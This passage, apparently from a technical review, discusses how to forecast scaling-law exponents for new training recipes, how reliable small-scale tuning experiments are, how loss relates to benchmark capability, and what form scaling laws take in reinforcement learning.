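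That independence may not hold in ordinary pretraining. In a single pass over the data with a fixed batch size, the number of training steps is proportional to the number of tokens. Zou and colleagues argue that the tightest limit dominates the loss. With these values, that would be the limit on training steps, and the measured slope would be 0.16 instead of 0.33. Changing β would change that slope even on the same text. In the simplified deep networks that Zou and colleagues analyze, β is at least 2 and can depend on the number of layers.

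The experiments used a synthetic classification task with 1,000 tokens and values of α from 1.3 to 2.1, and the data exponents closely matched the formula. But the values of γ and β come from the trained networks, and the theory only assumes that γ exists. A developer would have to measure γ and β for a new recipe, and nobody has done so on natural text.

*Effective Frontiers* still assumes that every learner picks up patterns in the same order. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) drops this assumption. In Wang's model, the target is a sum of components, and the j-th most important one contributes j^(−b) to the squared error until the learner acquires it. A learner may skip a component and acquire less important ones. If it has acquired components 1, 2, 4 and 6, its unbroken run from the top has length 2. If this length grows as N^ρ, where N is the total number of components acquired, Wang proves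 that the exponent with which the error falls as N grows can lie anywhere between ρ(b − 1) and the smaller of b − 1 and ρb.

With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on the order in which the model learns the components beyond the first gap. Two recipes can therefore have quite different exponents even if they train on the same data and their unbroken runs grow at the same rate.

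Wang's model also implies that the loss floor depends on the architecture, because any components an architecture cannot represent still contribute to the loss however large the network grows. Comparisons that assume the same floor for both recipes would then give the wrong slopes.

The model also predicts that the ranking of recipes can reverse between tasks, because a recipe that acquires the components of one task faster may be slower on another. A recipe with a steeper slope on web text might then not have a steeper slope on code. This prediction is testable, but the paper is a single author's theory and includes no new training runs. Wang reanalyzed published results on when skills emerge in four series of model checkpoints and concluded that these results could not isolate the mechanism.

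The pairing view can explain any slope after the fact, unless researchers measure what the learner has acquired without relying on its loss. Wang therefore proposes training at least two recipes on two kinds of task, measuring each recipe's internal representations in small runs, and using those measurements to predict the losses of larger runs. These predictions would be compared with a forecast that gives all recipes the same exponent. Until someone runs this test, the shared exponent is the simpler assumption, and it has a better record in extrapolation.

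### Recognizing a member of the class

If exponents are shared within a class, the developer needs to know whether the new recipe belongs to that class. By Liu and Gore's criteria, which take little compute to check, a looped transformer should keep the usual exponents as long as the mechanisms behind them are unchanged.

A 2026 experiment that Wang describes gives some reason to doubt this. A team compared two mixture-of-experts transformers with nearly equal parameters and compute per token, one that runs its middle layers twice and one that runs them once. The looped model had a steeper compute curve, and its advantage was largest on code. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so looping may not be the cause. But a developer judging the looped model by its design would probably have put it in the class and underestimated it.

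Developers cannot tell from a recipe's design whether it belongs to the class that Cagnetta and colleagues describe, because only training runs show whether it meets their fast-learning condition.

#### Why forecasts tend to underestimate successful recipes

No known limit forces a new recipe's exponent to stay close to the old one. The classical worst-case rate is for the hardest smooth target, so a learner that suits the structure of real text can beat it. Dębowski's ceiling applies to every learner, but estimates of it range from 0.05 to 0.44. Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility of an undiscovered class of architectures and learning algorithms with larger exponents than they measured. Their evidence is the convolutional result on synthetic languages, which they say may not carry over to natural ones. Liu and Gore disagree with them about what sets the exponents, but also expect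 better classes to exist and cite preliminary evidence for other classes.

A forecast that extends the old recipe's slope is more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic about the best model at a given scale, because developers can choose which recipe to use. If a new recipe has a steeper slope, they adopt it, and the best model beats the forecast. If the slope is shallower, they can go back to the old recipe, and the best model performs as forecast.

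Developers pick candidate recipes that did well in small runs, and some of those did well through luck or a poorly tuned baseline. In most comparisons, for example, Muon's measured advantage over AdamW stayed flat or shrank as models grew. For a recipe that has won only at small scale, the best guess is still the old recipe's exponent with a modest prefactor gain.

### Whether small runs can reveal the slope

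Small runs can reveal a scaling law, but only with far more tuning than most researchers do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on models with 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings and kept the best.

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
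| 4 | no scaling law visible |
| 16 | too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | law visible, extrapolation weak |
| 256 | accurate law |

Tuning the smallest models takes little compute, since each trains in under an hour on one GPU. They need careful tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore raises the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which makes the slope look too steep.

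Extrapolating settings from small runs to large ones can have the opposite effect. Developers often fit a straight line on log-log axes to the best learning rates of their small runs and extend it. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) shows that with AdamW the true curve can bend upward, so the extended line sets the learning rate too low for large runs. This raises their loss and makes the recipe's slope look too shallow. The experiments covered only GPT-2-style models on web text. Still, both errors depend on the recipe, so a comparison between a familiar recipe and a new one can be biased in either direction.

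Lourie and colleagues found that extrapolating a loss compounds small errors, even with thorough tuning. They recommend using small runs mainly for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs gains an advantage as models grow. Their example is where to place a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. Researchers took years to settle this question, but the small experiments clearly showed that placing the layers before each block works better as models grow.

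#### A practical check

In the most useful test, the developer trains models with the new recipe and a reference recipe on the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length, and tunes both recipes at every size. The developer then calculates how many times more data the reference needs to match the new recipe's loss. As with the optimizer speedups, a constant ratio means only the prefactors differ, and a rising ratio means the new recipe has a steeper slope, provided both recipes have the same loss floor.

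The range of data needed depends on how different the slopes are. Suppose the reference has a data exponent of 0.28 and the developer trusts a change in the ratio only when it reaches a factor of 1.5:

| Slope of the new recipe | Growth of the ratio with ten times more data | Range of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.51 times | about 10 times |
| 0.30 | 1.18 times | about 300 times |
| 0.29 | 1.09 times | about 85,000 times |

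A factor of 1.5 is a reasonable threshold given the noise between random seeds. Suppose the loss varies by 0.02 nats between seeds and the slope is about 0.3. A 0.02-nat error then changes the apparent amount of data by 13% when the reducible loss is 0.5 nats, and by a third when it is 0.2 nats. The ratio contains an error from each recipe, so the largest runs need several seeds.

Detecting a difference in exponents as large as 0.05 takes at least a tenfold range. A hundredfold range is much safer because it shows whether the ratio keeps rising or levels off. Most developers can't measure smaller differences. Ferbach and colleagues fitted their optimizer runs with one exponent for small scales and another for large ones, and the exponents differed by about 3% between optimizers. They wrote that confirming a gap would take larger experiments.

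If the ratio is constant, the developer can keep the reference exponents and refit only the scale factors for the new recipe. Volkova and colleagues do this because separate fits leave the exponents poorly determined. If the ratio rises, the old slope gives a conservative forecast. In either case, the developer should write down the prediction, train a run several times larger than any in the fit, and compare the result with the prediction.

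This check cannot detect a change that begins beyond its range. In the kernel theory, for example, feature learning steepens the slope only after a delay. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals at small scale and better at large scale, so small tests would lead developers to discard it.

### From loss to capability

Most people care about test loss only as a guide to what a model can do, and it seems to be a good guide for models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities even if their size, settings, architecture or tokenizer differ. If so, an unfamiliar recipe does not make the step from forecast loss to capabilities less reliable, as long as the training data stay the same.

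*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports this with models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching a dataset. The benchmark results of all the runs fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss. The paper measured accuracy on five easier tests, such as reading comprehension. Small models almost never answer correctly on harder tests, such as school mathematics and programming, so for those the paper measured the probability they gave to the right answer. That measure is itself a kind of loss, so its agreement with the validation loss is weaker evidence.

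Loss can become a poor predictor of benchmark scores when the training data change. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared open models trained on different data and found that models with the same validation loss could score differently on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with a new architecture trained to predict upcoming concepts. In the first stage of training, loss and benchmark scores improved together. In the second stage, the developers tried three configurations, and each had a lower training loss but worse scores than the one before, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked them in reverse order. The developers suspect that the training data in that stage did not match the benchmarks.

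Even a correct loss forecast can be hard to translate into a benchmark score. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) treats the MMLU score as an S-shaped function of loss, so the same fall in loss can raise the score a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near its ends. The paper also considers tasks with several steps, all of which must succeed. With ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises that of the whole task from 35% to 60%.

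An error in the estimated exponent therefore has a large effect on when a skill is predicted to appear. Suppose a model can do a task once its reducible loss falls to a fifth of today's value. With an exponent of 0.28, that takes about 310 times as much data, and with 0.33 about 130 times as much. As Wang notes, the crossing point also depends on the prefactor and the floor, so a skill appearing early does not by itself show that the exponent changed.

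### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Gundlach and colleagues leave this training out of their study, but cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. A forecast of pretraining loss does not capture these gains.

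In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, as in AlphaZero's self-play, and the developer controls only the problems and the checker. Changing the recipe therefore also changes the data.

The measured quantity is also different, because researchers track the share of problems solved instead of a loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped law for this pass rate R as a function of training compute C:

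R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Well beyond C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), which is again a power law, with the ceiling A in place of the loss floor E. In pretraining, researchers can argue that the text fixes the floor. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, however, different training methods had different ceilings, so a developer has to estimate a new ceiling for every recipe.

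Curves fitted to the early part of a run matched its later performance closely. But methods that looked better with little compute could be worse with a lot of it, so a developer who compares methods only on short runs may choose the wrong one.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most developers can afford. Several teams therefore use a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. The paper found that both laws fitted the measured range closely, with an average R^2 above 0.99. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning, where training is noisier.

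A made-up example shows why a good fit over a short range says little about a long one. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and B is 1. The straight-line law has the same value and slope as the S-curve at C_mid:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | S-shaped law | Straight-line law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 85% |
| 100 | 79% | 119% |

The two laws predict the same pass rate at twice the compute, but their predictions differ by ten percentage points at ten times the compute. At a hundred times, the straight line gives an impossible pass rate. Pretraining forecasts, by comparison, commonly extrapolate over a hundredfold increase in compute or more.

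Researchers have also used scaling laws in reinforcement learning outside language models, though *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes earlier work as scarce. Its team used fitted laws to plan a run of 10^19 operations on Craftax, a difficult game benchmark, and reached a record score of 54.0%. The paper also describes intrinsic performance, a 2023 measure that replaces an agent's score with the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an equally good agent, which puts different kinds of scores on a common scale. Finding that amount requires training agents at many levels of compute, so the measure cannot forecast results for a recipe that researchers have not already scaled up.
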